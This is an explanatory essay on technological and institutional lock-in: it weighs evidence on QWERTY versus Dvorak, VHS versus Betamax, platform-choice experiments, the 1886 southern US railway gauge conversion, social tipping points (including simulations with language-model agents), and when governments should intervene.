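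Liebowitz and Margolis are wary of claims that a neglected technology would have flourished with more research. Electric cars might have been better than petrol cars after a century of investment in batteries, but nobody can prove or disprove this. The trial in the example is easier to defend because its value depends only on odds that people could have estimated at the time.

### The case against QWERTY

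In his 1985 article, David concluded that the typewriter industry had standardised too early on "the wrong system". Christopher Latham Sholes had rearranged an alphabetical keyboard to stop the metal typebars from jamming. They struck the paper from below, so the typist couldn't see the damage when they jammed. Later machines avoided the problem, and some offered an "Ideal" keyboard whose home row, DHIATENSOR, could be used to spell more than 70% of English words. QWERTY still won because of the three conditions David identified.

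David's evidence that the result was bad came mainly from a much later rival, the keyboard that August Dvorak and William Dealey designed in the 1930s. David reported that US Navy experiments in the 1940s had shown that retraining typists on it would pay for itself within ten days of full-time work.

Five years later, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, said they had found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. Their shorter account, Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996), describes these trials:

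| Trial | Typists | Result |
|---|---|---|
| US Navy, 1944 | 14 retrained on Dvorak; 18 given more training on QWERTY | Dvorak group rose from 32 to 56 words a minute after 83 hours; QWERTY group improved by 28% from 29 |
| General Services Administration, 1956 | 10 retrained on Dvorak; 10 matched QWERTY typists joined later | Dvorak group needed well over 25 four-hour days to regain its old speed, then improved more slowly than the QWERTY group |
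| Western Electric, 1973 | 6 retrained on Dvorak | 2.6% faster than on QWERTY after 104 hours |
| Oregon State University, 1978 | Typists retrained on Dvorak | Up to 97.6% of their QWERTY speed after 100 hours |

The Navy trial measured improvement differently for its two groups. The report compared each Dvorak typist's first and last tests, but for the QWERTY group it compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four, which understated their progress. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that the change to the starting scores alone cut the measured QWERTY gain by almost half. Even if doubled, the QWERTY group's 28% gain would be below the Dvorak group's 75%, so this correction doesn't reverse the result. But the report doesn't explain how the Navy chose either group, and Dvorak, who held the keyboard's patent, was the Navy's leading expert on such studies and reportedly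 ran the trial.

Earle Strong's trial for the General Services Administration, which buys equipment for the US government, was better controlled. It still involved only 20 people, and it compared the two groups' progress when the Dvorak typists had just finished about 100 hours of intensive practice and the QWERTY typists were starting theirs. The QWERTY typists may therefore have had easier improvements left to make. The trial is good evidence that the government shouldn't have retrained its typists, but weaker evidence about which keyboard is faster in the long run.

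All four trials retrained people who already knew QWERTY. Finding out whether the world would be better off if it had started with another keyboard requires studying beginners. Time magazine reported that children at the University of Chicago's school learned to type twice as fast on Dvorak. But Liebowitz and Margolis point out that the Dvorak studies compared these pupils with students of other ages in ordinary high schools, who took different tests. They also cite studies of finger movements that put the difference between the keyboards at only a few percentage points.

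### Could anyone have profited from replacing it?

The ten-day figure is hard to reconcile with David's point that employers were reluctant to retrain typists who might leave. An employer who recovered the whole cost in ten days would have little reason to care if the typist left after a year. Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that the investment would repay itself at least 23 times in the first year. It is hard to believe that every large office overlooked such a return.

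A small gain in speed may not justify retraining. If the Western Electric typists did no useful work during their 104 hours of training, they would need 4,000 hours of typing, or about two years of full-time work, to make up the lost time with a 2.6% gain in speed. Many typists would have changed jobs by then. A slightly worse keyboard could therefore stay in use for the reasons David gave, but the loss would be small.

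Liebowitz and Margolis also found that QWERTY had faced real competition. Typing contests were common, but popular histories credit QWERTY's success to just one, held in Cincinnati in 1888, which Frank McGurrin, supposedly the world's only touch typist, won on a QWERTY machine. A few months later, Thomas Osborne typed 142 words a minute for five minutes on a Caligraph, which had a different keyboard. This evidence refutes the story that a single lucky contest decided the outcome, although speed records depend heavily on who is typing.

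They go further and infer from the failure of the rival keyboards that none had a real advantage. That assumes what they are trying to prove, since a better keyboard could also have failed because typists already knew QWERTY. Computers provide a somewhat better test because anyone can change the layout almost for free. Few people do, but a beginner who learns Dvorak will still find QWERTY on most shared computers.

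### How well the layout suited the first typewriters

In *Separating Myth from Probability* (2011), the economist Neil Kay used simple computer searches of texts to test whether QWERTY was a poor design even for its original purpose. On Sholes's machine, typebars next to each other were the most likely to jam. Kay argues that Sholes gave neighbouring typebars to letters that rarely occur together in English, such as F and V. He published the argument in a journal in 2013.

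*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025) repeats his main result. In the roughly 145,000 words of Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, neighbouring typebars would have come up in succession 146 times with QWERTY (about once every 1,000 words) and 2,358 times with Dvorak (about once every 60). QWERTY's count is unlikely to be this low by luck, which is strong evidence that the layout suited the first machines. Language Log's *QWERTY forever* notes that some historians still trace parts of the layout to telegraph operators.

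Stephen Margolis welcomed Kay's work and suggested testing French and German too. Kay then argued in *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY* (2013) that the French AZERTY and German QWERTZ keyboards were also efficient adaptations to local needs.

Kay's result corrects the idea that QWERTY was a blunder from the start, but it doesn't contradict David's complaint. David had already said that Sholes designed the layout to reduce jamming, and he objected that the industry standardised on it just as that reason was disappearing. He later wrote that Remington's engineers never imagined touch-typing manuals. QWERTY was therefore a sensible choice on the evidence available in 1873, and any loss that followed was second-degree at that stage. Other keyboards were available to test by the 1890s, so the case for an avoidable mistake has to be about that decade. No good trial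 from the period compares beginners on QWERTY with beginners on the Ideal keyboard.

Galbraith and Kay also argue that QWERTY lasted because it is efficient on modern keyboards. Typing is generally faster when successive letters use different hands, and QWERTY alternates hands throughout four of the five most common three-letter sequences. But for the ten common pairs *th, he, in, er, an, re, on, at, en* and *nd*, a touch typist changes hands eight times on Dvorak and five times on QWERTY. Which layout alternates more depends on the sequences counted, so hand alternation can't explain why nearly everyone uses QWERTY.

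### VHS and Betamax

Betamax is a weaker example of a good technology losing to a bad one. Arthur suggested that if the claims for Betamax's quality were true, the market might have chosen the inferior format. According to Liebowitz and Margolis, the magazine *Consumer Reports* reviewed the two formats four times and found the VHS picture better twice, the Betamax picture better once, and no difference once. The formats used very similar technology, but Sony chose a cassette the size of a paperback for Betamax, while JVC chose a larger one for VHS that held more tape.

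Sony launched Betamax in April 1975 with a recording time of one hour and had almost no competition in the American market for two years. In the summer of 1977, RCA began selling a VHS machine that recorded for four hours and cost $1,000. Zenith cut the price of its Betamax machine to $996, but VHS was outselling Betamax within months, and by more than two to one by the middle of 1979. Every manufacturer except Sony had adopted VHS by 1984. Broadcasters, who rarely exchanged tapes with home users and cared more about editing, standardised on a version of Beta.

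This history fits Liebowitz and Margolis's argument well. Both formats had owners who could recruit partners and cut prices, and buyers abandoned an early leader for a feature they wanted. But VHS arrived before most households had bought a recorder, so its success didn't depend on many people replacing their machines and tapes. The case shows that a two-year lead can be too small to lock in a market, but we can learn little from it about what happens once nearly everyone has bought the leading product. David adds that even in this case, neither side had foreseen how important film rental would become.

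### Competing platforms in the laboratory

People can dispute which product was better in a historical example, but researchers can decide this in advance in an experiment. In *The Quest for QWERTY*, Hossain and Morgan (2009) had participants choose repeatedly between two platforms, one of which paid less when everyone used it, and controlled how much of a head start each platform had. According to the summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009), participants never got stuck on the inferior platform in sixty contests, even when it had a substantial head start.

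Even an impressive record of zero failures in sixty contests doesn't mean the risk is zero. If the true failure rate were 5% and the contests were independent, sixty successes in a row would still happen about once in 20 such experiments. Hossain, Minor and Morgan (2011) later found in *Competing Matchmakers* that markets always moved to the more efficient platform when the platforms differed mainly in quality. Each of those markets had only four or eight players, according to Kellogg Insight's *Why Markets Tip to One Platform (or Not)*. In a group that small, one person who tries the better platform is a quarter or an eighth of the market, which gives the others a good reason to follow, whereas a typist who tried a new keyboard in 1900 had no such influence.

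The result is also sensitive to the payoffs. *Platform selection in the lab* (2014) replicated the original finding and then increased what players earned when they failed to coordinate. The change didn't affect any player's best response to the others, but players stopped coordinating reliably on the better platform. They also did worse overall when the inferior platform started as a monopoly. The most likely explanation was that players learned from their recent earnings without reasoning through the whole game. Markets may therefore escape an inferior platform easily when mistakes are costly and quickly apparent, but less easily when failing to coordinate earns nearly as much as coordinating.

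*The Qwerty Phenomenon* argues that earlier studies rejected lock-in partly because they ignored people's preference for what they already have. Participants are unlikely to develop such a preference for a platform after using it for a few minutes, but years of practice on a keyboard could produce a strong one.

### Outcomes that nobody can buy their way out of

Castaldi and Dosi argue that history can lead to bad outcomes, and that this is more likely with institutions than with machines. They cite the economist Richard Nelson's distinction between *physical technologies*, such as vaccines and electricity, and *social technologies*, the ways people organise and coordinate what they do. Physical technologies tend to improve more steadily because people can test them and write down what works. A doctor can give a vaccine to one group and not to another, but a country that adopts a new constitution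 usually changes many other things at once and can't run the old constitution alongside for comparison.

Liebowitz and Margolis partly agree. In their encyclopedia entry, they say that the argument about profits applies less well outside markets, where people may have no voluntary way to pay for an improvement. Slavery is their starkest example. Even if freedom would have increased total wealth, enslaved people couldn't make an enforceable contract to pay slaveholders from their future earnings. Slaveholders also benefited from slavery and had the power to keep it, so the problem wasn't a failure to coordinate. An outcome can therefore be terrible even if nobody could profit from ending it, and judging slavery only by its effect on total wealth leaves out most of what was wrong with it.

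Castaldi and Dosi use Easter Island as an example of a society that moved from bad to worse. They rely on a 1995 article by the geographer Jared Diamond, who wrote that the islanders cut down their forests, ran short of food and fell into war before Europeans arrived. Castaldi and Dosi call this an archetype of a common process in which institutions and individual behaviour change together and lead a society to progressively worse arrangements.

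Later evidence contradicts the population collapse at the centre of that story. Dylan Davis and colleagues (2024) used satellite images to map the island's rock gardens, where people grew sweet potatoes among stones that protected the soil. The gardens covered far less land than earlier estimates suggested, enough to help feed a few thousand people but not the much larger population that was supposed to have crashed. Víctor Moreno-Mayar and colleagues (2024) analysed the genomes of 15 islanders who lived between about 1670 and 1950. A severe crash in the 1600s would have left a mark on their genetic diversity, but the analysis found none. The results fit a small population that grew until the 1860s, when Peruvian slave raids and epidemics devastated the island.

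Easter Island is a poor example of self-inflicted collapse because its people kept feeding themselves after they lost their forest, though the genetic evidence can't rule out smaller declines or periods of hardship. The claim that institutions can get worse doesn't depend on this case, and slavery is much better evidence that a harmful institution can last. To show that a society drifted into a worse arrangement by its own choices, a historian would need evidence of how people lived before and after, and of an alternative they could have reached.

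## Looking for ways out of a locked-in position

A harmful lock-in isn't necessarily permanent. Castaldi and Dosi describe six forces that can free a system from its past. People can trigger some of these deliberately, while others depend mostly on events that nobody inside the system controls.

| Force | Sign that it is at work | How far people can bring it about |
|---|---|---|
| Invasion, or import of outside forms | The first adopters are those who deal most with outsiders | Firms and governments can copy a foreign method, but they can't choose when an invader arrives |
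| Incomplete social adaptation | People's private opinions differ from what they say and do in public | A secret ballot or an anonymous survey can expose the gap, but what happens next is hard to predict |
| Deviant behaviour that spreads | People with no prior commitment to the new behaviour take it up and don't go back | A committed group can organise itself, but it may be too small |
| Heterogeneity | Alternatives still have skilled users | People can protect variety in advance, but it is hard to recreate once lost |
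| Selection on several criteria | An arrangement still does one of its jobs well, but needs ever more expensive workarounds to do another | The strain usually builds up unplanned, though a new legal requirement can add to it |
| New technological paradigms | Newcomers succeed with knowledge that the old specialists lack | Research funding improves the odds, but nobody can schedule a discovery |

### Imports and new paradigms

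A new technology with no users has little chance of displacing a locked-in one, but a technology already established elsewhere has a better chance because it arrives with trained people, suppliers and proof that it works. Conquerors have often imposed their institutions, but firms also import foreign methods voluntarily. Castaldi and Dosi give the examples of Taylorism, the American practice of dividing work into timed and standardised tasks, and later Japanese management methods.

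Importing a complete system also avoids the problem of local peaks. The factory manager rejected both the new machines and the new layout after trying each on its own. A manager who visits a factory that already combines them can copy the combination without discovering it independently. But a firm that copies only one part of a foreign system may do worse than before and wrongly conclude that the whole system is bad.

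A new paradigm can make an installed base irrelevant. Once photographers had digital cameras, the thousands of shops that processed 35-millimetre film no longer gave film an advantage. But a new paradigm frees people only from the parts of the old system it replaces. Nikon kept its 1959 lens mount on its digital cameras, so photographers could keep using lenses they already owned. QWERTY survived the change from typewriters to computers because typists already knew how to use it.

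### Strain and variety inside the system

Many arrangements have to satisfy several criteria at once. A company's routines, for example, have to solve technical problems and also keep the peace between people whose interests conflict. Castaldi and Dosi call the resulting balance "meta-stable", meaning that it survives small disturbances but can give way if the arrangement gets steadily worse at meeting one of the criteria. Their example is the collapse of the centrally planned economies, where formal hierarchies, incentives and actual decision-making power matched less and less. This is plausible, but every large organisation has some mismatch, so an observer would have to show that it was growing before treating it as a warning sign.

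Differences among users can prevent lock-in in the formal models, and they can also help end it. If everyone gains equally from a change, each person may wait for the others, but users who gain much more than the rest may move first and make the change worthwhile for the next group. Something like this happened on the railways of the southern United States.

### How the southern railways changed gauge

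At the start of the 1880s, almost 70% of track in the American South had a 5-foot gauge, while nearly all track elsewhere in the country was compatible with the standard gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches. Puffert's *Standardization of Track Gauge on North American Railways* describes the first conversions as a bandwagon. The Illinois Central converted its 548-mile southern route in 1881 to join up its own system. That led a connecting line to convert in 1882, and the Mobile and Ohio followed in 1885. Each conversion created new breaks in gauge within the South and put the remaining 5-foot lines at a greater disadvantage.

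The rest of the railways changed gauge together. Gross (2019), in *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility*, points out that most of the southern railways belonged to a cartel, the Southern Railway and Steamship Association, which fixed freight prices. The members discussed the gauge problem at the cartel's annual convention in July 1885. In February 1886 they agreed on a date and on a gauge of 4 feet 9 inches, which the Pennsylvania Railroad already used and was close enough to the standard gauge for trains to run on both.

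In the weeks beforehand, the companies prepared the track and took some engines and cars out of service to adjust their wheels. Traffic stopped on 30 May. Over about 36 hours on 31 May and 1 June, workers moved one rail three inches inwards along 13,000 miles of line, and trains were running again by the evening of 1 June. According to Puffert, crews converted another 1,500 miles of branches and sidings a few days before or after, and converting the rolling stock took several months.

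The railways paid for the work themselves. Gross estimates a total of at least $1.2 million, or about $92 a mile, while Puffert gives a figure of $150 a mile for track and equipment. The work was cheap by either estimate because the southern lines were lightly built. Narrowing the Ohio and Mississippi Railroad in 1871 had cost $1,066 a mile, excluding work on engines and cars. Still, the Louisville and Nashville, the largest southern railway, spent the equivalent of 37% of its net income for the year.

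### Why they had to move together

Gross explains the need for coordination with a model of two railways laid end to end. The border line meets the standard-gauge network, and the interior line lies beyond it. If only the border line converts, the break in gauge moves further south. If only the interior line converts, freight must cross two breaks instead of one. In the following made-up payoffs, which fit his model, conversion costs each company 10, and each cell lists the border line's net gain first.

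| | Interior line keeps 5 feet | Interior line converts |
|---|---|---|
| **Border line keeps 5 feet** | 0, 0 | −3, −13 |
| **Border line converts** | −4, 0 | 10, 4 |

Neither company wants to convert first, but once both have converted, neither wants to go back. Both outcomes are stable, though both companies prefer the second. A patient border line might convert first and accept a loss of 4 for a while, expecting the interior line to follow because it would then gain 4 by converting. Gross acknowledges that the South might eventually have standardised in this way, but later and less abruptly.

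He also argues that the cartel gave the railways a reason to invest in conversion. If two identical routes compete until their prices only just cover running costs, customers get all the savings from conversion and neither route recovers what it spent. By holding prices up, the cartel let its members keep the savings. But this conclusion depends on very fierce competition. Railways elsewhere had also found other solutions. The Pennsylvania Railroad leased lines across Ohio and New Jersey and then adjusted their gauges. Two American companies paid much of the cost when Canada's Great Western Railway added a standard-gauge rail to its route between New York and Michigan. The cartel was one way, and probably a fast one, to get separate owners to act together.

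Gross used its records to measure the effect of removing the breaks in gauge on 52 routes from northern ports to inland southern cities. Steamships didn't cross the breaks, so he compared their freight with the railways'. A break added the same cost to a short journey as to a long one, so removing it should have helped railways most on short routes. On the shorter routes, the average rail share of freight rose from 40% to 56%. The effect disappeared at roughly 700 to 750 miles.

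Of the 36 routes for which Gross had prices, prices had changed on only two a year later, both by small increases. Shippers got better service, but the railways seem to have kept nearly all the money saved. By the end of June, the Louisville and Nashville's shares had returned 17 percentage points more than expected from the market's movement.

Gross also found that total shipments grew no faster on short routes than on long ones, which is good evidence that the early gains were traffic taken from steamships rather than new trade. But the comparison can't detect an increase that was equally large on every route. Trade may also have responded after 1890, when the records stop.

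### Adapters as a cheaper exit

Before converting to a common gauge, railways used *gateway devices*, which let incompatible systems work together without either being replaced. Some railways laid a third rail so that trains of two gauges could share a line. Others lifted each car with a steam hoist and swapped its bogies, the frames that hold the wheels. Cars with extra-wide wheels could run on both gauges where the two differed by an inch or so.

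A gateway weakens lock-in because someone who leaves the majority keeps some of the benefit of belonging to it. In Arthur's model, suppose that each user of one technology is worth a fraction $g$ as much to users of the other. With a preference gap of 2 and a gain of 0.1 from each adopter, A's lead $d$ now overcomes an S-buyer's preference for B only when

$$0.1(1-g)\,d > 2, \qquad \text{or} \qquad d > \frac{20}{1-g}.$$

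If $g = 0.75$, A's lead has to exceed 80 instead of 20 to lock in the market. A market locked in to A with a lead of 60 would open up again, because S-buyers would go back to buying B. The adapter has to work in both directions, because one that lets only A's users benefit from B's users makes A even more attractive.

The Erie Railroad's third rail shows how a gateway can help people leave a standard gradually. Once the company laid it along its main line in New York, more than 20 connecting companies, with a total of 1,500 miles of track, could change gauge when it suited them. Engines that could not be converted stayed in service until they wore out.

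Gateways can also be poor substitutes for converting to a new standard. Canada's Grand Trunk Railway began testing adjustable wheels in 1869, found that they worked badly, and decided in 1872 to convert its gauge. In the American South, cars with exchanged bogies had to travel slowly and could tip over on curves, and the exchange yards needed large stocks of spare wheels. One company, the Cincinnati, New Orleans and Texas Pacific, spent $33,355 on its breaks in gauge in 1885, not counting delays and lost business. Converting cost about 1.6 times its annual spending on the breaks, so it would have paid for itself in just over a year and a half. A gateway is cheap when traffic is light, but its cost grows with every car that crosses, while conversion is mostly a one-time expense.

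### Hidden preferences

Unlike railway managers, who could discuss the gauge openly, people who dislike a political system or a social custom often can't say so. Castaldi and Dosi argue that people never adapt completely to the roles society gives them, and that the gap between those roles and what people actually think can be a powerful source of change. The economist Timur Kuran, whose work they cite, calls hiding one's real wishes under social pressure *preference falsification*. Because people see only what others do in public, a system can look popular when most people privately oppose it.

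Suppose that 100 people all dislike a rule, but each will object only after enough others have. Two people need to see one objector, one person needs to see two, another needs to see three, and so on, up to one who needs to see 99. Nobody objects, so the rule looks secure. Then one of the two boldest people loses patience and objects anyway. The other joins in, which is enough for the person who needed two, and soon all 100 are objecting.

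If the person who needed two objectors instead needs three, the protest stops at two people. An anonymous survey would find unanimous opposition in both groups, and even questions about courage might not reveal the difference. This is why a revolt can surprise everyone and still look inevitable afterwards. Private discontent is therefore a sign that a system could change suddenly, but a poor guide to when.

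Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2021), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, tested a threshold model in groups whose members' preferences gradually moved away from an established norm. In 96% of the groups, the model correctly predicted whether the norm would change. The people who started a change tended to be more willing to take risks than others and to dislike conformity more. When participants could set the penalty for nonconformity, they set it too high and kept harmful norms going. This accuracy is encouraging, but the experimenters controlled the incentives, and nobody can observe incentives as clearly in a real society.

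In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, YS (2026) put 20 language-model agents into each of 100 imaginary discussions and told 16 of them that they privately opposed the policy under discussion. Between 64% and 94% of these opponents went along with it in public, depending on the model. After one participant openly objected, opposition rose sharply in at most 26% of the discussions for seven of the eight models, and in 48% for GPT-4o. The instructions had told the private opponents that they wanted to fit in, but conformity was still 52% to 92% when YS removed the strongest prompts to conform. These agents seldom followed a lone objector, but that is weak evidence about people, who have their own reasons for keeping quiet.

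### How large a minority has to be

Castaldi and Dosi's third force is the behaviour of people who deviate whatever others do, which can tip a whole group into a new pattern. This is hard to test outside the laboratory because a minority may grow while the majority is changing its mind for other reasons. Centola, Becker and colleagues solved this problem in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018) by choosing the size of the minority themselves.

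The researchers recruited 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the members met in random pairs and each typed a name for a face in a photograph. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then introduced confederates who always used the same alternative name.

The old name survived in the five groups where these confederates made up less than 25% of the members (21% at most). On average, only 6% of the other participants in those groups were using the new name at the end, and those who had tried it eventually went back. In the five groups where confederates made up 25% to 31%, most of the other participants switched. In one pair of groups, the group that switched had only one more confederate than the group that didn't.

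The threshold is below one-half because people remember only some of their encounters. In the researchers' model, people choose whichever name they have met more often recently. Someone who remembers twelve partners will switch if at least seven of them used the new name. This happens by chance about once in 1,500 sets of twelve if 15% of partners use the new name, and about once in 70 if 25% do. Each person who switches then makes the new name more common for everyone else, at least for a while. Longer memories raise the threshold, because chance majorities become rarer.

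Centola and colleagues warn that the tipping point isn't always 25%. Their participants had no attachment to the old name and lost only a little money when they failed to match, so we shouldn't expect the same result if a quarter of Arthur's drivers changed sides of the road. With ten groups, the experiment is good evidence that a tipping point can exist, but much weaker evidence of where it would be in other settings. In accounts of real changes, it ranges from 0.3% of a population, for some linguistic and social changes, to 40%, for the place of women in corporate leadership.

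Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran a similar test on groups of 24 or 48 copies of a language model. The agents met in pairs, chose one of two letters, and gained points for matching, seeing only their last few encounters. Once a group had settled on a letter, the researchers added agents that always chose the other. The share of these agents needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2%, or one agent in a group of 48, to a 67% majority.

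Much of this variation came from the letters. As agents interacted, they developed a collective preference for one letter, even when a single agent with no memory had shown none. Groups gave up the less favoured letter easily but resisted giving up the other. Copies of Llama 3.1 abandoned the less favoured letter even without committed agents. Researchers may therefore credit a small minority with a change that was already under way. They can check by running the same group without the minority.

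Flint Ashery and colleagues tested four models that are now old, in small groups where any agent could meet any other. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, confirm with other models that the threshold depends on which convention is established and which is challenging it. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, find that it also depends on who interacts with whom. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) calls social simulations based on language models "still unreliable". These simulations can show that thresholds vary, but not what the threshold would be for a human campaign.

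### Do people create their own paths?

In the accounts given so far, people mostly react to a situation they inherited. The management scholars Raghu Garud and Peter Karnøe think this leaves out too much. In their view, which they call *path creation*, entrepreneurs knowingly depart from established practice, accept poor results for a time, and recruit others until the new practice can sustain itself. One of their cases is 3M's Post-it Note, whose developers persisted with a weak adhesive in a company that valued strong ones and found a use for it that nobody had asked for.

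Arthur's model takes the starting conditions, the chance events and the strength of the feedback as given. Garud and Karnøe argue that the people involved partly create all three, by helping to set the starting conditions, exploiting accidents and deliberately building up feedback. On this view, lock-in is a temporary state that people have to keep renewing. Garud and Karnøe also recognize that materials, other people and earlier events shape what any one person can do, so an entrepreneur who believes in total control may keep putting money into a failing project.

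Deliberate action deserves a place in the explanation. Castaldi and Dosi mention David's study of Thomas Edison's personal role in the early struggle over electricity supply, and the southern railways could not have converted in two days without planning. But critics object that path creation explains persistence and change equally well. Its proponents can attribute a technology's survival to people keeping it going and its disappearance to people creating something else, so the theory gives no reason to expect one outcome over the other.

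The gauge change illustrates the difficulty. Southern railway managers were presumably just as purposeful in 1880 as in 1886, but by 1886 more freight was crossing the region's border, several neighbouring lines had converted, and the cost of the remaining breaks of gauge had grown. An observer could have measured these changes beforehand and used them to judge whether a conversion was becoming more likely. Path creation is better at explaining how the managers used the opportunity, including why they planned an engineering project through a price-fixing cartel.

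## Deciding when to intervene and how hard to push

A subsidy large enough to decide an open contest between technologies may achieve nothing a few years later. Arthur concluded in 1983 that timing is all-important under increasing returns and matters little under diminishing returns. His model also gives a rough estimate of how much delay matters. Suppose, as before, that R-buyers prefer technology A by 2, S-buyers prefer B by 2, each earlier adopter adds 0.1 to a technology's payoff, and a technology locks in once it is 21 adopters ahead.

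### Tilting an open contest

A government that wants A to win pays one S-buyer in ten just enough to choose it. Half of all buyers are S-buyers, so 55% of arrivals now choose A for as long as the contest stays open. Let $w(d)$ be A's chance of winning when its lead is $d$. The next buyer raises the lead by one with probability 0.55 and lowers it by one with probability 0.45, so

$$w(d) = 0.55\,w(d+1) + 0.45\,w(d-1), \qquad w(21) = 1, \quad w(-21) = 0.$$

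The solution is

$$w(d) = \frac{1-\rho^{\,d+21}}{1-\rho^{42}}, \qquad \rho = \frac{0.45}{0.55} \approx 0.818.$$

An S-buyer's preference for B shrinks by 0.1 for each adopter in A's lead, $d$, so each payment has to be just over $2 - 0.1d$. The last column below gives the average total the government has paid by the time one technology locks in.

| A's position when the payments begin | A's chance without them | A's chance with them | Average total paid |
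|---|---|---|---|
| 18 ahead | 93% | over 99.9% | 0.8 |
| Level | 50% | 98.5% | 14 |
| 10 behind | 26% | 89% | 24 |
| 18 behind | 7% | 45% | 17 |

The total is lower from 18 behind than from 10 behind because B often wins quickly and the payments stop. Arthur thought tilting a market would be especially effective when it was already close to locking in the preferred technology. The top row supports this, since a government in that position can remove nearly all the remaining risk for less than the cost of converting one S-buyer at the start.

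The payments add most to A's chances when A is 10 behind, because from a level start it would win half the time anyway. But a government that wants to be fairly sure A wins must push much harder if it starts late. For a 90% chance, the government must convert about one S-buyer in 20 from a level start, one in ten when A is 10 behind, and more than one in three when A is 18 behind.

### Reopening a closed one

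Once B locks in, even R-buyers choose it. If B leads by $L$, an R-buyer who chooses A gives up $0.1L$ and gains only 2, so the government has to pay more than

$$0.1L - 2.$$

That is 8 at a lead of 100 and 98 at a lead of 1,000. An S-buyer would need 12 or 102.

Paying only the R-buyers wouldn't reduce B's lead on average, because S-buyers are just as common and would go on choosing B. To bring the lead down steadily, the government has to pay everyone, at an average of $0.1L$ each. Reducing it from 100 to 20, where R-buyers begin to choose A without payment, costs about

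$$0.1\,(21 + 22 + \dots + 100) = 484.$$

The same calculation gives about 50,000 for a lead of 1,000. A lead ten times as large costs roughly a hundred times as much to undo, because there are more buyers to pay and each needs a larger payment. After that spending, A would still be 20 behind, with a 2.4% chance of winning without further help.

A government may want to keep both technologies in use, as many governments do with road and rail. Arthur warned that this leaves little room for error, because small subsidies won't revive the option that has fallen behind and large ones will drive out the dominant one. Suppose B leads by 100 and the government offers a permanent subsidy of 10 on every purchase of A. This exactly cancels B's advantage from adoption, so R-buyers return to A, S-buyers stay with B, and the lead drifts at random again. Sooner or later it will either fall below 80, after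 which everyone buys A, or rise above 120, after which everyone buys B.

These figures share the limits of Arthur's model, which leaves out buyers' expectations and sellers' pricing. In a real market, a believable promise to support A might persuade some people to choose it without being paid, and the owner of B might respond by cutting B's price. A government that couldn't tell the two types of buyer apart would also have to pay many R-buyers who would have chosen A anyway.

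Late intervention is much cheaper if the benefits of adoption eventually stop growing. If they can't exceed 3 for either technology, no R-buyer ever needs to be offered much more than 1, however large B's lead becomes. The estimate of 50,000 applies only if each new adopter keeps making the leader more attractive.

### Knowing too little, then acting too late

The calculations also assume that the government knows A is better, but it usually doesn't know this early on, when a push is cheap. The British scholar David Collingridge described this dilemma in 1980. While a technology is still easy to change, people can't foresee its harms, and by the time the harms are clear, the technology is so embedded that changing it is slow and expensive.

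Paul David made a similar argument about technical standards later that decade. He described a *narrow policy window*, a brief period of uncertain length in which a government can influence the outcome at moderate cost. He called governments *blind giants* because they have the most power over a network technology just when they know least about how to use that power.

Adding invented levels of confidence to the model illustrates the trade-off. Suppose officials are 60% sure that A is better when the contest is level, 90% sure when A is 10 behind, and certain when it is 18 behind. If they intervene at one of these points by converting one S-buyer in ten, the better technology wins 60%, 81% or 45% of the time, respectively. In this example, officials do best to wait for better evidence but act before they are certain. If they learned more slowly or the market moved faster, intervening when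 the contest is level would be the best of the three options.

Collingridge advised favouring decisions that are easy to correct if they turn out badly. In a 2000 essay, David similarly recommended keeping options open for longer than markets would, and using the time to gather information about each one. He rejected the idea that path dependence obliges governments to pick winners.

Governments can keep a contest open by supporting whichever technology is behind. If they pay one in ten of the leader's natural supporters to choose the trailing technology, the market locks in after about 3,090 buyers on average, instead of 441. The payments total about 345, far more than the 14 needed to tilt the market towards A from a level start.

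In a divided market, buyers benefit less from earlier adoption, a larger loss that doesn't appear in any budget. After 1,000 purchases, this benefit is worth 100 to a new buyer if everyone has chosen the same technology, but only 50 if the market is evenly split. A long contest also leaves more people, whom David called *angry orphans*, owning the losing technology.

Whether to wait therefore depends on how quickly useful evidence will arrive, as David recognised. Suppose option A is 60% likely to be better than option B, choosing the wrong one would mean a loss of 100, and each year of delay would mean a loss of 10. Committing to A now has an expected loss of 40. If there is a 30% chance each year of learning which option is better, waiting a year avoids an expected loss of 12, which is more than the 10 lost to delay, so it is better to wait. If the chance is only 20%, waiting avoids an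 expected loss of 8, so it is better to commit now.

Arthur considered two ways to pay for exploration. One was to give pioneers limited rights to compensation from later users, much like a patent. If the right covers a single design, latecomers can easily avoid it, but if it covers something as broad as steam propulsion, it discourages others from exploring the same field. The other was for governments to fund promising but unpopular technologies. This is difficult because nobody can be sure of the eventual return, and Arthur gave the controversy over solar energy subsidies as an example. Solar panels have since become one of the cheapest ways to generate electricity, but officials in 1983 may not have been able to distinguish them from the many energy technologies that disappointed their backers.

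### The submarine reactor that moved ashore

Most nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, so called because their coolant is ordinary water. In a pressurised-water reactor, high pressure keeps the water from boiling, and the water passes its heat to a second loop that produces steam. In a boiling-water reactor, the water boils in the core.

In *Nuclear Power Reactors*, Cowan (1990) treated light water reactors as a case of lock-in to a technology reputed to be inferior to its rivals. He attributed their dominance largely to the US Navy, which adopted them early for submarines and developed them intensively, giving them a long head start by the time a civilian market appeared. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International likewise reports that light water was not an obvious choice for power stations, and that gas-cooled reactors seemed poised to dominate in the first years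 of civilian nuclear power.

If Cowan is right, the Navy was an unusual blind giant. It knew it needed a reactor that would fit in a submarine, and its spending skewed the competition among civilian reactor designs even though it wasn't trying to find the best one for supplying a city's electricity.

The main objection is that rival reactor designs were tried and failed. *Innovation Pathway Study* (Gillespie, Johnson and colleagues, 2016), a history written for the US Department of Energy, describes how the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran American reactor research, built many kinds of experimental reactor from 1951. From 1955 the commission helped electricity companies build demonstration plants. The study concludes that light-water reactors proved the most economical and reliable in both sets of trials, and that the commission concentrated on them after the alternatives failed.

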